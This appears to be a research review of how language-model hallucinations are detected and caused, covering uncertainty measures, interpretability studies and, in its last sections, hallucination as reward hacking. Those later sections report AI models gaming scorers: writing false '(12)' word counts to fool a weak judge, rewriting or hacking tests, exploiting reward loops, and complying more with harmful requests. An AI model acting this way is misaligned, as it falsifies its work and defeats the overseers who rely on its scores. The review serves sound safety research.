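Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0, and ten split evenly among five groups give about 1.61. (Some versions weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them.) A high value suggests that the model is guessing. But the measure doesn't detect any error that the model repeats. If the Ebola article gives the altered date of 2021 and the model answers "2019" from memory all ten times, the entropy is 0 even though every answer is unfaithful.

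The second signal comes from inside the model, from its attention weights, which determine how much a Transformer draws on each earlier token when it computes a new one. Each layer has several sets of these weights, called heads. In 2025, Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that in a few heads the weight on the immediately preceding token tends to drop when the model is writing something wrong.

Their method, RAUQ, starts by picking the head in each layer that gives the preceding token the most weight on average. It then moves through the response and computes a confidence for each token,

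*c*ₜ = α*p*ₜ + (1 − α)*a*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁,

where *p*ₜ is the token's probability, *a*ₜ is the weight on the preceding token, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose α is 0.5, the token has a probability of 0.8 and the previous confidence was 0.9. A weight of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.67, while a weight of 0.1 gives about 0.45. Finally, the method averages −log *c*ₜ over the response and reports the value from the most uncertain layer.

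Hajji and colleagues used the same method, except that they replaced the attention weight on the preceding token with the average weight on all the prompt's tokens. They reasoned that a model is probably relying on memory if it pays little attention to an article while answering questions about it.

### Errors about the world and errors about a source

Hajji and colleagues compared these signals on six open models that are small by current standards, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For closed-book errors, they used the short Wikipedia questions and the invented names from *HalluLens*. For source errors, they used questions about passages, taking the counterfactual and inconsistent problems from FaithEval and unanswerable questions from SQuAD v2.

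Semantic entropy detected closed-book errors best, but it did poorly on the source errors, where the measures that averaged attention over the prompt did best. In the published figures for Qwen on inconsistent passages, for example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while attention to the prompt reached 0.72. The contrast disappeared when all the datasets were pooled. Semantic entropy then scored between 0.75 and 0.80 across the six models, and ordinary RAUQ between 0.77 and 0.80. This supports the objection that pooling errors of different kinds can hide a difference between them.

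The comparison gave the attention measures an advantage, however. Hajji and colleagues tried nine values of α and kept the one with the highest AUROC on *HalluLens*, SQuAD v2 and FaithEval, the same benchmarks they used to compare the methods. They did not tune semantic entropy this way. Tuning one number is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.25, but it makes smaller differences hard to trust.

It is also unclear what attention to the prompt contributed. Ordinary RAUQ, which uses only attention to the preceding token, already scored 0.71 on the inconsistent passages, and averaging attention over all earlier tokens, including the model's own, scored the same 0.72 as averaging over the prompt. Hajji and colleagues attribute these equal scores to low attention values. Since the weights add up to one, their average over *m* prompt tokens cannot exceed 1/*m*. With a prompt of 500 tokens, the second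 term adds at most 0.002 to the confidence, so the score depends almost entirely on the token probabilities. Yet perplexity, which uses only those probabilities, scored 0.50.

One possible explanation is that the measure works partly by picking out long answers. The confidence of an answer's first token can't depend on earlier tokens. If it is simply the token's probability, then α lowers the confidence of every token except the first, and longer answers look more uncertain.

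Another problem is that Hajji and colleagues label an answer intrinsic if it "contradicts or oversteps" the context, which includes answers that a model invents when the passage has none. Such an answer is an unsupported addition under Ji and colleagues' definitions. Of the three source tests, only the counterfactual one is mainly about contradictions. The experiment therefore compares errors in closed-book tasks with errors in grounded tasks, and provides little evidence about whether contradictions differ from additions.

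### Forty-six measures on four tasks

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures on four datasets: the three tests from *HalluLens* and RAGTruth, in which people labeled responses to supplied documents for conflict and baseless information. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, because RAGTruth's labels cover only existing responses from these and a few other models. The researchers ran each existing response back through the model that wrote it to recover the probability of every token.

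The table gives the AUROC of five signals, averaged over the three models. The attention score is a different measure from RAUQ and sums contributions from all the tokens in a response.

| Signal | Supplied documents (RAGTruth) | Short Wikipedia questions | Long Wikipedia answers | Invented names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| RAUQ | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
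| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy again worked on short closed-book questions and failed on source errors. But RAUQ did hardly better on RAGTruth, scoring 0.44, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.71 that Hajji and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different models and documents, and Agnimo and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 instead of tuning it. Whatever explains the gap, RAUQ is not a general detector of source errors.

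Agnimo and colleagues compared whole rankings of the measures using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of measures that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When the model stayed the same and the dataset changed, τ averaged between 0.09 and 0.13, which means that two measures kept the same order only about 55% of the time. When the dataset stayed the same and the model changed, τ averaged 0.71 for long Wikipedia answers, 0.66 for short questions, 0.34 for RAGTruth and 0.30 for invented names.

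The attention score and the number of tokens were among the best signals both on RAGTruth, which supplies a document, and on invented names, a closed-book test. On long Wikipedia answers, also a closed-book test, both were slightly worse than guessing. The table therefore doesn't show the three closed-book tests resembling each other more than they resemble RAGTruth.

Some of the disagreement between datasets may be noise. Llama 2 7B accepted 1,928 of the 2,000 invented names, which leaves only 72 correct refusals to compare with the errors. People labelled the responses in RAGTruth and a language model labelled those in the other datasets, but this difference seems not to matter much for the rankings. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the judge with another language model, the old and new rankings had correlations of at least 0.9.

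### Contradictions and additions in the same responses

RAGTruth allows a more direct comparison because both conflict and baseless information occur in responses to the same prompts. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 45 of the measures by how well they detected each type. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 7B, 0.85 for Llama 2 13B and 0.93 for Mistral. Spearman's correlation is usually larger than Kendall's τ, but this doesn't explain the gap, since a τ of 0.13 would typically correspond to a Spearman correlation of only about 0.2.

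So a measure that finds contradictions well in these responses usually finds additions well too, but its success on RAGTruth does little to predict how well it will do on Wikipedia questions. This suggests that errors may differ more between tasks than between contradictions and additions. A task determines what the model has to find or recall, how long it writes and when it should abstain, and all of these could affect the signals.

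This result has two limitations. Many responses contain both types of error and count towards both rankings, so the rankings are bound to agree somewhat. Of the 616 Llama 2 13B responses that contain a conflict, 364 also contain baseless information. Conflicts were also easier to detect. With all three models, the best measure for conflict scored higher than the best one for baseless information (0.68 against 0.58 for Llama 2 7B).

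The agreement also depends on how one measures success. The correlations above concern whether a response contains an error. Agnimo and colleagues also scored responses by the share of their text that was wrong, and measured how much average quality improves when one discards the most uncertain responses first. On that criterion, the rankings for conflict and baseless information were negatively correlated, from −0.12 to −0.56. A simpler criterion, the correlation between a measure's score and the share of wrong text, gave positive values again, from 0.18 to 0.72. The evidence that the two types are similar is therefore fairly secure for whether a response contains an error, but uncertain for how much of the response is wrong.

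### What length can explain

A longer response is more likely to contain an error, even if each of its claims is just as reliable as those in a shorter one. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a response with five claims has about a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with thirty claims has about a 79% chance.

Agnimo and colleagues sorted Llama 2 13B's RAGTruth responses into five groups by length, and the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Using only the number of tokens to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of 0.75 for this model, higher than any of the uncertainty measures. Length could also indicate which task the model was doing, since the descriptions of businesses contain errors far more often than the other RAGTruth responses. Within a group of similar length, the number of tokens was only slightly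 better than guessing.

A signal that tracks response length will detect contradictions and additions alike, whatever produced them, so it can distort the comparison between kinds. The attention score is probably such a signal. Its correlation with the number of tokens was 0.61, perhaps because it sums a contribution from each token. Length could also partly explain why semantic entropy fails on RAGTruth, where responses average 194 tokens. Ten samples of that length will seldom all mean the same thing, even when each is accurate.

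Length doesn't explain everything, though. For Mistral, the probability of the whole response still separated good from bad responses within every length group, with an AUROC of 0.64 or more. For both Llama models, the same measure fell to about chance or below. The three models may therefore differ in whether their errors show up in the probabilities.

### The same systems on different tests

A common cause might also show in error rates across systems. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 commercial models a grounded test, a closed-book test, and tests that used images and web search. The suite comes from Google, whose models took the first two places overall in the results announced in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

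The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, chosen because they were hard for several open models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the grounded test, which requires a long response based on a document in the prompt. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judge models check whether the response addresses the request and then whether the document fully supports the response. Contradictions and unsupported additions both fail the second check, so the score cannot show which of the two a model is prone to.

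The models rank differently on the two tests. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on the closed-book questions and fourteenth on the grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth and second. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.28. With only 15 models, that is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one. The low correlation also doesn't show a special divide between answering from memory and answering from sources, because the closed-book and web-search rankings correlate no more strongly (0.23), even though both tests ask for facts about the world.

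Comparing a company's larger model with a smaller or faster one from about the same time shows a clearer pattern. The table gives the percentage of responses each model got right.

| Models | Closed-book | Grounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 55.8 and 16.0 | 69.6 and 58.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 63.2 and 30.7 | 74.2 and 69.9 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 58.6 and 15.8 | 54.7 and 43.1 |
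| o3 and o4-mini | 57.1 and 20.5 | 36.2 and 29.3 |

The lighter model in each pair scored 32 to 43 points lower on the closed-book questions, but only 4 to 12 points lower on the grounded ones. This may be because a smaller network stores fewer facts but can still read a document fairly well. The companies may also have trained the two models differently, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But the result fits the view that missing knowledge causes many closed-book errors and few grounded ones.

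The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions from one model version to the next. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the closed-book score rose from 63.2 to 76.4 and the grounded score fell from 74.2 to 69.0. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.1 on the grounded test and slightly worse on the closed-book test. But both scores fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, by 20 points on the grounded test and 13 on the closed-book test.

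Even a high correlation would have been weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because general ability alone could produce it. A low correlation is slightly more informative, because it means general ability has not ranked the models in one order. But it doesn't show that the mechanisms are separate, because all 15 models come from leading companies and may differ too little in general ability for its effect to show. Other differences, such as how readily a model abstains, can also hide a common cause.

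The closed-book score that Cheng and colleagues report is the share of correct answers, so a model gains nothing by saying that it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the company Artificial Analysis, also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This "hallucination rate" was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor*.

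GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the test at that time, so the 86% must be a share of the remaining 43%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. A model can answer more questions correctly than its competitors and still guess far more often when it doesn't know the answer. These three models are newer than the ones in the FACTS results, so the two sets of scores can't be used to compare the same systems.

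Summarisation leaderboards measure a third kind of error, how often a short summary departs from its article. The best known is run by Vectara, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that answers questions from customers' documents. Rates on ordinary news articles can be very low; GPT-4o's was 1.5% at the end of 2024. At such low rates, a handful of summaries can change a model's rank, so a weak correlation with closed-book scores would not be surprising even if both kinds of error had the same cause.

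## What happens inside the model in different kinds of error

Detectors and leaderboards can show that two kinds of error tend to occur together, but not what causes them. To find the cause, researchers have to change something in a model or its prompt and see which errors change with it. They have tested several suspected causes this way. A model may fail to detect that it lacks a fact, its stored knowledge may override the text in the prompt, or it may answer wrongly even though it could have recalled the right answer.

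Most of these experiments rely on how a Transformer builds up its predictions. The model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that vector. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward networks, which process one token at a time, add information of their own, and researchers commonly regard them as the place where a model stores facts. Some properties of a text, such as whether a name is familiar, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers can strengthen such a property by adding a multiple of its direction *d* to the vector *x*,

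*x* → *x* + α*d*,

and then watch how the output changes. They call this steering.

### Missing knowledge that the model fails to notice

If a user asks when an obscure athlete was born, a model can reliably decline to answer only if something in its computation signals that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

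To find the signal, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each vector as a combination of a few components from a very large set. They scored each component separately on four types of entity, taking the share of unknown entities that activated it minus the share of known entities that did. They then picked the component with the highest minimum score across the four types, so it had to work for songs as well as for athletes. This component responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". Its counterpart for known entities responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

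Next, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. With the "unknown" direction added, it refused almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that direction, it refused much less often. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. A larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

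Part of the effect comes from changes in attention. Some attention heads in the later layers retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name, and they attend less to unfamiliar names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to familiar names too, so the signal that leads to refusal probably also impairs recall.

This shows what makes a model stop answering but not what determines the answer it invents, so it is better evidence about refusal than about hallucination. The push was also strong, about twice the length of the model's own vectors, and a signal of ordinary strength might matter less.

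The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so pre-training alone seems to be enough for a model to detect unfamiliar names. This is compatible with the statistical account of invented birthdays. A base model may detect that a name is unfamiliar and still write a date, because detecting that doesn't give it the right date.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the computations of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, they found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and that "known entity" circuits override this default, sometimes wrongly. A review of the paper gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model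 lacks the fact needed to answer.

If this is right, models should be more likely to hallucinate about half-known subjects than about completely unknown ones. *HalluLens* offers some indirect support, since GPT-4o accepted recombined real names far more often than invented businesses, events and products. However, the benchmark measured only outputs, and the two sets of names differ in other ways. The steering results from Gemma are less favourable. If familiarity were the main control on refusal, adding the "known" direction should have reduced refusals more than it did, unless Gemma doesn't refuse by default the way Claude does.

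This evidence comes from questions that a model has to answer from memory. If a model is instead asked to find a restaurant's closing time in reviews that don't mention it, the restaurant's name may still be familiar, so a signal for unfamiliar names would not indicate that the answer is missing.

Another component that Ferrando and colleagues found might apply more widely. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they looked for components that predict errors on questions the model answered. The best one separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It also responds to ordinary sentences about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. If the component represents missing information in general, the model might also use it for gaps in a document, but they tested how well it predicts errors only on closed-book questions.

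### Stored knowledge and the supplied text

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) proposed the most detailed explanation of errors about a source in *ReDeEP*. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, the collection of responses to supplied documents, and suspected that two parts of the model work against each other. Copying heads, a type of attention head, carry content forward from the supplied text, while feed-forward layers add what the model learned in training.

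They devised a score for each part. For an attention head, they took the tenth of the source's tokens that it attended to most and averaged their final vectors to get *e*. They then compared *e* with the vector *x* of the token at the current point in the response:

context score = (*e* · *x*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*x*‖).

An attention head's score approaches 1 when the response closely resembles the text that the head attended to. For a feed-forward layer, the parametric knowledge score measures how far the layer changes the probabilities for the next token, which are calculated from the vectors before and after the layer. "Parametric" means stored in the model's weights.

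Faithful responses had higher context scores than hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. Hallucinated responses had higher knowledge scores in the later feed-forward layers. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41). A further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the relevant text but the model lost the information afterwards.

To test whether these parts matter, they added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward layers, then measured how the model's loss on faithful responses changed. Both changes affected the loss more than the same changes to other heads and layers, which shows that the model needs these parts working normally to predict faithful text. The test doesn't show what the disturbed model would have written instead, which could be contradictions, additions or nonsense. In a separate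 test, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever the two scores together indicated a likely error. This made responses somewhat more truthful, as judged by GPT-4o.

It is less clear that stored knowledge overrides the source. The knowledge score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, regardless of what that change contains. Sun and colleagues also compared faithful responses for which the model already had the answer stored with hallucinated ones for which it didn't. The feed-forward layers added less when the answer was stored. A high score therefore can't simply mean that the model is using a stored fact, and it might equally reflect a guess.

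The context score has a different problem, which is that it measures how closely a response resembles the source, and an unsupported response will resemble it less almost by definition. A difference found in 98% of the heads also looks too general to come from a few specialised ones. Some of the difference may come from RAGTruth's mix of tasks, which have widely different error rates.

Contradictions and unsupported additions both count as hallucinations in this experiment. An override could explain a contradiction, such as an answer from memory that conflicts with the article in the prompt. It explains additions less well, because when a model invents a restaurant's opening hours, the source gives no hours to override. The same feed-forward layers might also supply the invented details, but we can't tell from this experiment because its labels don't separate the two kinds of error.

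### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can give a false answer even when it has learned the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) had models answer a large set of closed-book questions six times each. They classified a fact as known to a model if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and they left out the cases in between.

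They then put the known questions into prompts that might mislead the model. The mildest prompt asked for factual and precise answers, and another made the request in the voice of an invented persona. Another, full of spelling mistakes, described a student named Bob who only needed a pass mark. The strongest placed three other questions with false answers before the real one. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of known questions that three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) then got wrong.

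| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for factual answers | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Story about Bob | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Three false answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

Even a prompt that simply asked for accuracy produced errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

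Simhi and colleagues next tried to correct both types of error by adding a sentence that asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any problems in the text. This instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. Such an instruction can't supply a fact that a model doesn't have, and they attributed the few corrections in the second group to questions they had labelled wrongly.

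The contrast is convincing, but the reason for the corrections is uncertain. The added sentence is almost the same as the request that had produced errors in the mildest prompt. It may have helped mainly by changing the prompt, which gave an unstable answer another chance to come out right. The format also differed, with three worked examples in the test of knowledge and only one in the milder prompts, so some of the errors may have little to do with the prompts' wording.

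They also used a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to sort responses into correct answers, errors of ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right 60% to 70% of the time for the prompt with false answers and about 50% of the time for the others, compared with 33% for guessing. So the two types of error leave somewhat different traces inside the models, but they are hard to tell apart.

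This agrees with the earlier finding that two mechanisms produce false factual answers. According to Ferrando and colleagues' summary of that work, the early layers sometimes supply too little information about the subject, and the later layers sometimes fail to extract the right detail. These mechanisms may correspond to ignorance and error despite knowledge, but the link is unproven because Simhi and colleagues sorted errors by the model's repeated answers, not by the components that produced the errors.

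All these errors occurred in closed-book tasks, but the distinction between lacking knowledge and failing to use it may also be useful for source errors. When a model contradicts an article, the right answer was in the prompt, so the error is more like a failure to use knowledge. Inventing a closing time is more like a lack of knowledge, because the answer may be in neither the reviews nor the model's memory. If the analogy holds, reminding the model to read carefully might prevent some contradictions, but preventing inventions would require the model to abstain or use a better source.

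### Over-compliance as a shared cause

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes over-compliance as a common cause of hallucination and quite different failures. It defines over-compliance as a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truthfulness, safety or integrity. On this view, a model that invents an answer and a model that gives in to a mistaken user are both supplying what the user seems to want.

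They looked for the tendency in single neurons, the units of a feed-forward network. For each of six open models, they collected 1,000 trivia questions that it answered correctly ten times out of ten, and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer, using the ratio

‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where *h* is the output of the feed-forward layer and *h*ⱼ is the part that comes from neuron *j* alone. A classifier then learned to predict false answers from these contributions, under a penalty that pushed it to ignore most neurons. It kept fewer than one in a thousand.

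These few neurons identified false answers to trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about things that don't exist. All of these detection tests were closed-book.

To test for over-compliance, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), adopt a false claim from a supplied passage, drop a correct answer when a user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. As the factor rose, however, the smallest model gave way to doubt more often at first and then less often.

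The same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and later training changed them less than the average neuron in most of the models. If over-compliance is a common cause, training on human preferences probably didn't create it, though it could have strengthened it.

A later re-test supports only part of this. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. In Gemma, the classifier still detected hallucinations well on trivia (AUROC 0.81) and biomedical questions (0.97), but less well on questions from web searches (0.63). However, 19 of the 22 neurons they examined were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, and no neuron was selected in all three datasets. A classifier trained on trivia still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions. The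 signal therefore seems to carry over between closed-book datasets, but it is spread over many neurons, and the search finds only a sample of them.

The effect of switching the neurons off is harder to interpret. If they produced false answers, the model should have become more accurate without them, but Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have nothing to do with these particular neurons. The medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Cavus and colleagues take these shifts as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but the shifts are small and in the opposite direction from the one expected. Their scoring rule may explain the direction, because it counted refusals as wrong. If the model declined more often with the neurons off, its accuracy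 could fall even though it made up fewer answers. They didn't repeat the tests of over-compliance, so the evidence for that part of the claim still comes from the original experiment.

Another way to look for a link is to compare whole directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues) extracted directions for traits such as hallucination and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to study the side effects of steering. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that showed one of the two traits, adding the matching direction during training so that the model would learn less of the trait itself. They removed the direction before testing. The table gives the success rate (%) of attempts to make the model carry out harmful requests, first without steering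 and then with the strongest steering.

| Model | Hallucination data | Sycophancy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 → 22 | 8 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 → 4 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91 → 6 | 48 → 48 |

Models trained to make things up also complied with far more harmful requests, which fits the idea of over-compliance. But steering affected the two behaviours differently. Most of the fall in harmful compliance happened at moderate strengths, when the hallucination score was still above 96%. The sycophancy direction had little effect, though it should have had a similar one if a single tendency caused all three failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had weakened the models' tendency to refuse and that steering mostly counteracted this. They ran each condition once and didn't compare the two directions with each other, so the result gives reason to doubt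 a single tendency but doesn't rule one out.

Over-compliance can also reduce errors about a source. Gao and colleagues took their passages from the counterfactual part of FaithEval, where following the false passage is the correct response, but they counted it as over-compliance. By FaithEval's standard, amplifying their "hallucination" neurons made the models more faithful. Given the altered Ebola article, a more compliant model would be more likely to answer "2021" and less likely to answer "2019".

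Over-compliance should have the opposite effect when the source doesn't contain the answer. An over-compliant model would be more likely to invent a closing time than to respond that the reviews don't give one. So even if over-compliance causes both false answers from memory and some unsupported additions, we should expect it to produce fewer contradictions of this kind. Researchers could test this by scaling the same neurons on passages that lack the answer and on passages that conflict with what the model has learned, and counting the two kinds of error separately.

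## When an error counts as proxy optimisation

Over-compliance would be a property of the model. Proxy optimisation is a relation between an error and a score, so nobody can establish it from a model's output or internal activity alone. They also need to know how developers used the score. Four marks identify it:

1. A score stands in for the goal.
2. The erroneous output has a higher expected score than the best honest output available to the model.
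3. Training or selection on that score made the error more frequent.
4. Changing the score makes the error less frequent.

An honest output can be a real attempt at the task or an admission that the model can't do it.

An experiment in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) shows how the marks apply. In one task, the user wanted a letter from a famous chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The reward came from a weaker judge model that was bad at counting. The model in training learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one.

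The weak judge's verdict served as a proxy for the real word count, a false label could pass where an honest attempt might fail, and training made such errors more common. Establishing the fourth mark would require another training run with a judge that can count. Each false label is both a reward hack and a hallucination, because it makes a false statement about the sentence beside it.

The first mark alone is weak evidence because nearly every score has it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. That brief statement of the result is too strong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are wrong, but it ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

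*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second mark: a hard programming task where an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. The hack is therefore more likely to score well, even though it never achieves the goal.

The third mark separates errors that a score would reward from errors that it actually made more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning. On one test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero did so in 13.9%. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers one model family and one test, and developers may have changed more than the reward.

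The fourth mark is the most direct test of cause, but it requires new training or selection, because editing the scoring rule doesn't change a finished model. Even then, behaviour that the old rule created may take time to disappear.

### Whether the model could have done better

A model's ability to do better is a separate question from whether a score favoured its error. The two can combine in four ways.

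| | A score favours the error | No score favours the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model could have done better | An agent rewrites the tests for a program it could have repaired | Llama answers "Arctic fox" although it has learned that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear |
| The model could not have done better | A model that can't count words reliably adds false word counts | An agent misjudges its position and walks into lava |

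The lava example comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which had language models move through small grid worlds. In some worlds the reward differed from the designer's goal, and in others the two were identical. In one world where they were identical, GPT-5-mini walked into lava after wrongly concluding that it was level with a safe gap. It averaged about −34 points in that world, where the maximum was about 40. This is an error of inability, because the mistake lowered a reward that matched the designer's goal.

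A hack can also be the best option available to a model that can't do the task. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests to work with and kept another set hidden. Stronger and weaker models both did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Greater ability therefore seems to reduce this kind of hacking, though even the best models did better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

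So evidence that a model lacked a fact doesn't rule out that an incentive also influenced its invented answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate the two influences by comparing obscure questions that have answers with questions that have none. The model's ability to retrieve an answer is meant to be nearly the same in both cases, while the honest response differs.

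The marks also exclude some behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. In a boat-race grid, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect reward repeatedly. It averaged 9.4 points on the visible reward and 12.7 on the hidden measure of the goal. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and averaged 24.1 and 48.4. Completing laps therefore scored better even on the reward that GPT-5-mini was supposedly exploiting. Unless GPT-5-mini couldn't complete laps, its behaviour lacks the second mark. It also lacks the third, since Çağatan and Zhao hadn't trained it on that reward. When they trained smaller models on rewards in these worlds, the visible reward rose and the hidden one didn't improve, which is much better evidence of proxy optimisation.

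### Why intent is not required

Selection can favour a flawed output without any plan to exploit the flaw. Suppose a model gives a particular bad answer once in 200 attempts, and a scorer rates that answer above all others. If a program draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns the bad answer with probability

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

This probability is 0.5% for one draw, about 39% for 100 draws and over 99% for 1,000. The model hasn't changed or learned anything about the scorer. In an example Wahi calculates with these probabilities, the average true quality of the selected answers rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. Training can work similarly, by making high-scoring outputs more likely.

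A model's internal activity may still help predict a hack. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used ordinary stories to find an internal direction that represents a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, activity along this direction rose before models hacked the tests. Subtracting a moderate amount of it reduced cheating in Qwen3.6-27B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal distinguished hacks from honest successes but not from honest failures. At least in that model, we would still need the score to tell a hack from an error caused by inability.

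### The case for one family

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, make the broadest case for treating fabricated reasoning and hallucination as reward hacking. They write *r*\* for the true objective and *r̃* for the reward used in training, and define the proxy gap for a prompt *x* and output *y* as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*).

They define reward hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that raise *r̃* while lowering *r*\*. Their proxy compression hypothesis is that three interacting processes cause this.

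Compression reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same reward. Amplification occurs when training or selection makes the scorer's mistakes more common in the output. Co-adaptation occurs when developers revise the scorer in response to the model, then train the model further on the new scorer. Over several rounds, the model and scorer may come to share blind spots.

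This account is appealing because it can explain long-winded answers, flattery and invented reasoning by the same process. A long answer may look thorough, agreement may please a rater, and a plausible explanation may score higher than an admission of uncertainty. Compression produces the first mark and creates opportunities for the second, while amplification corresponds to the third. Co-adaptation isn't necessary, since a model can exploit a scorer that never changes.

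The evidence about hallucination is narrower than the hypothesis. Most of the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite under that heading concern written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Such reasoning can accompany a correct answer and contain no false claim about the world, so it is a different fault from inventing a birthday or closing time. The scores that Wang and colleagues discuss are used after pre-training, so their account doesn't explain errors that a base model already makes.

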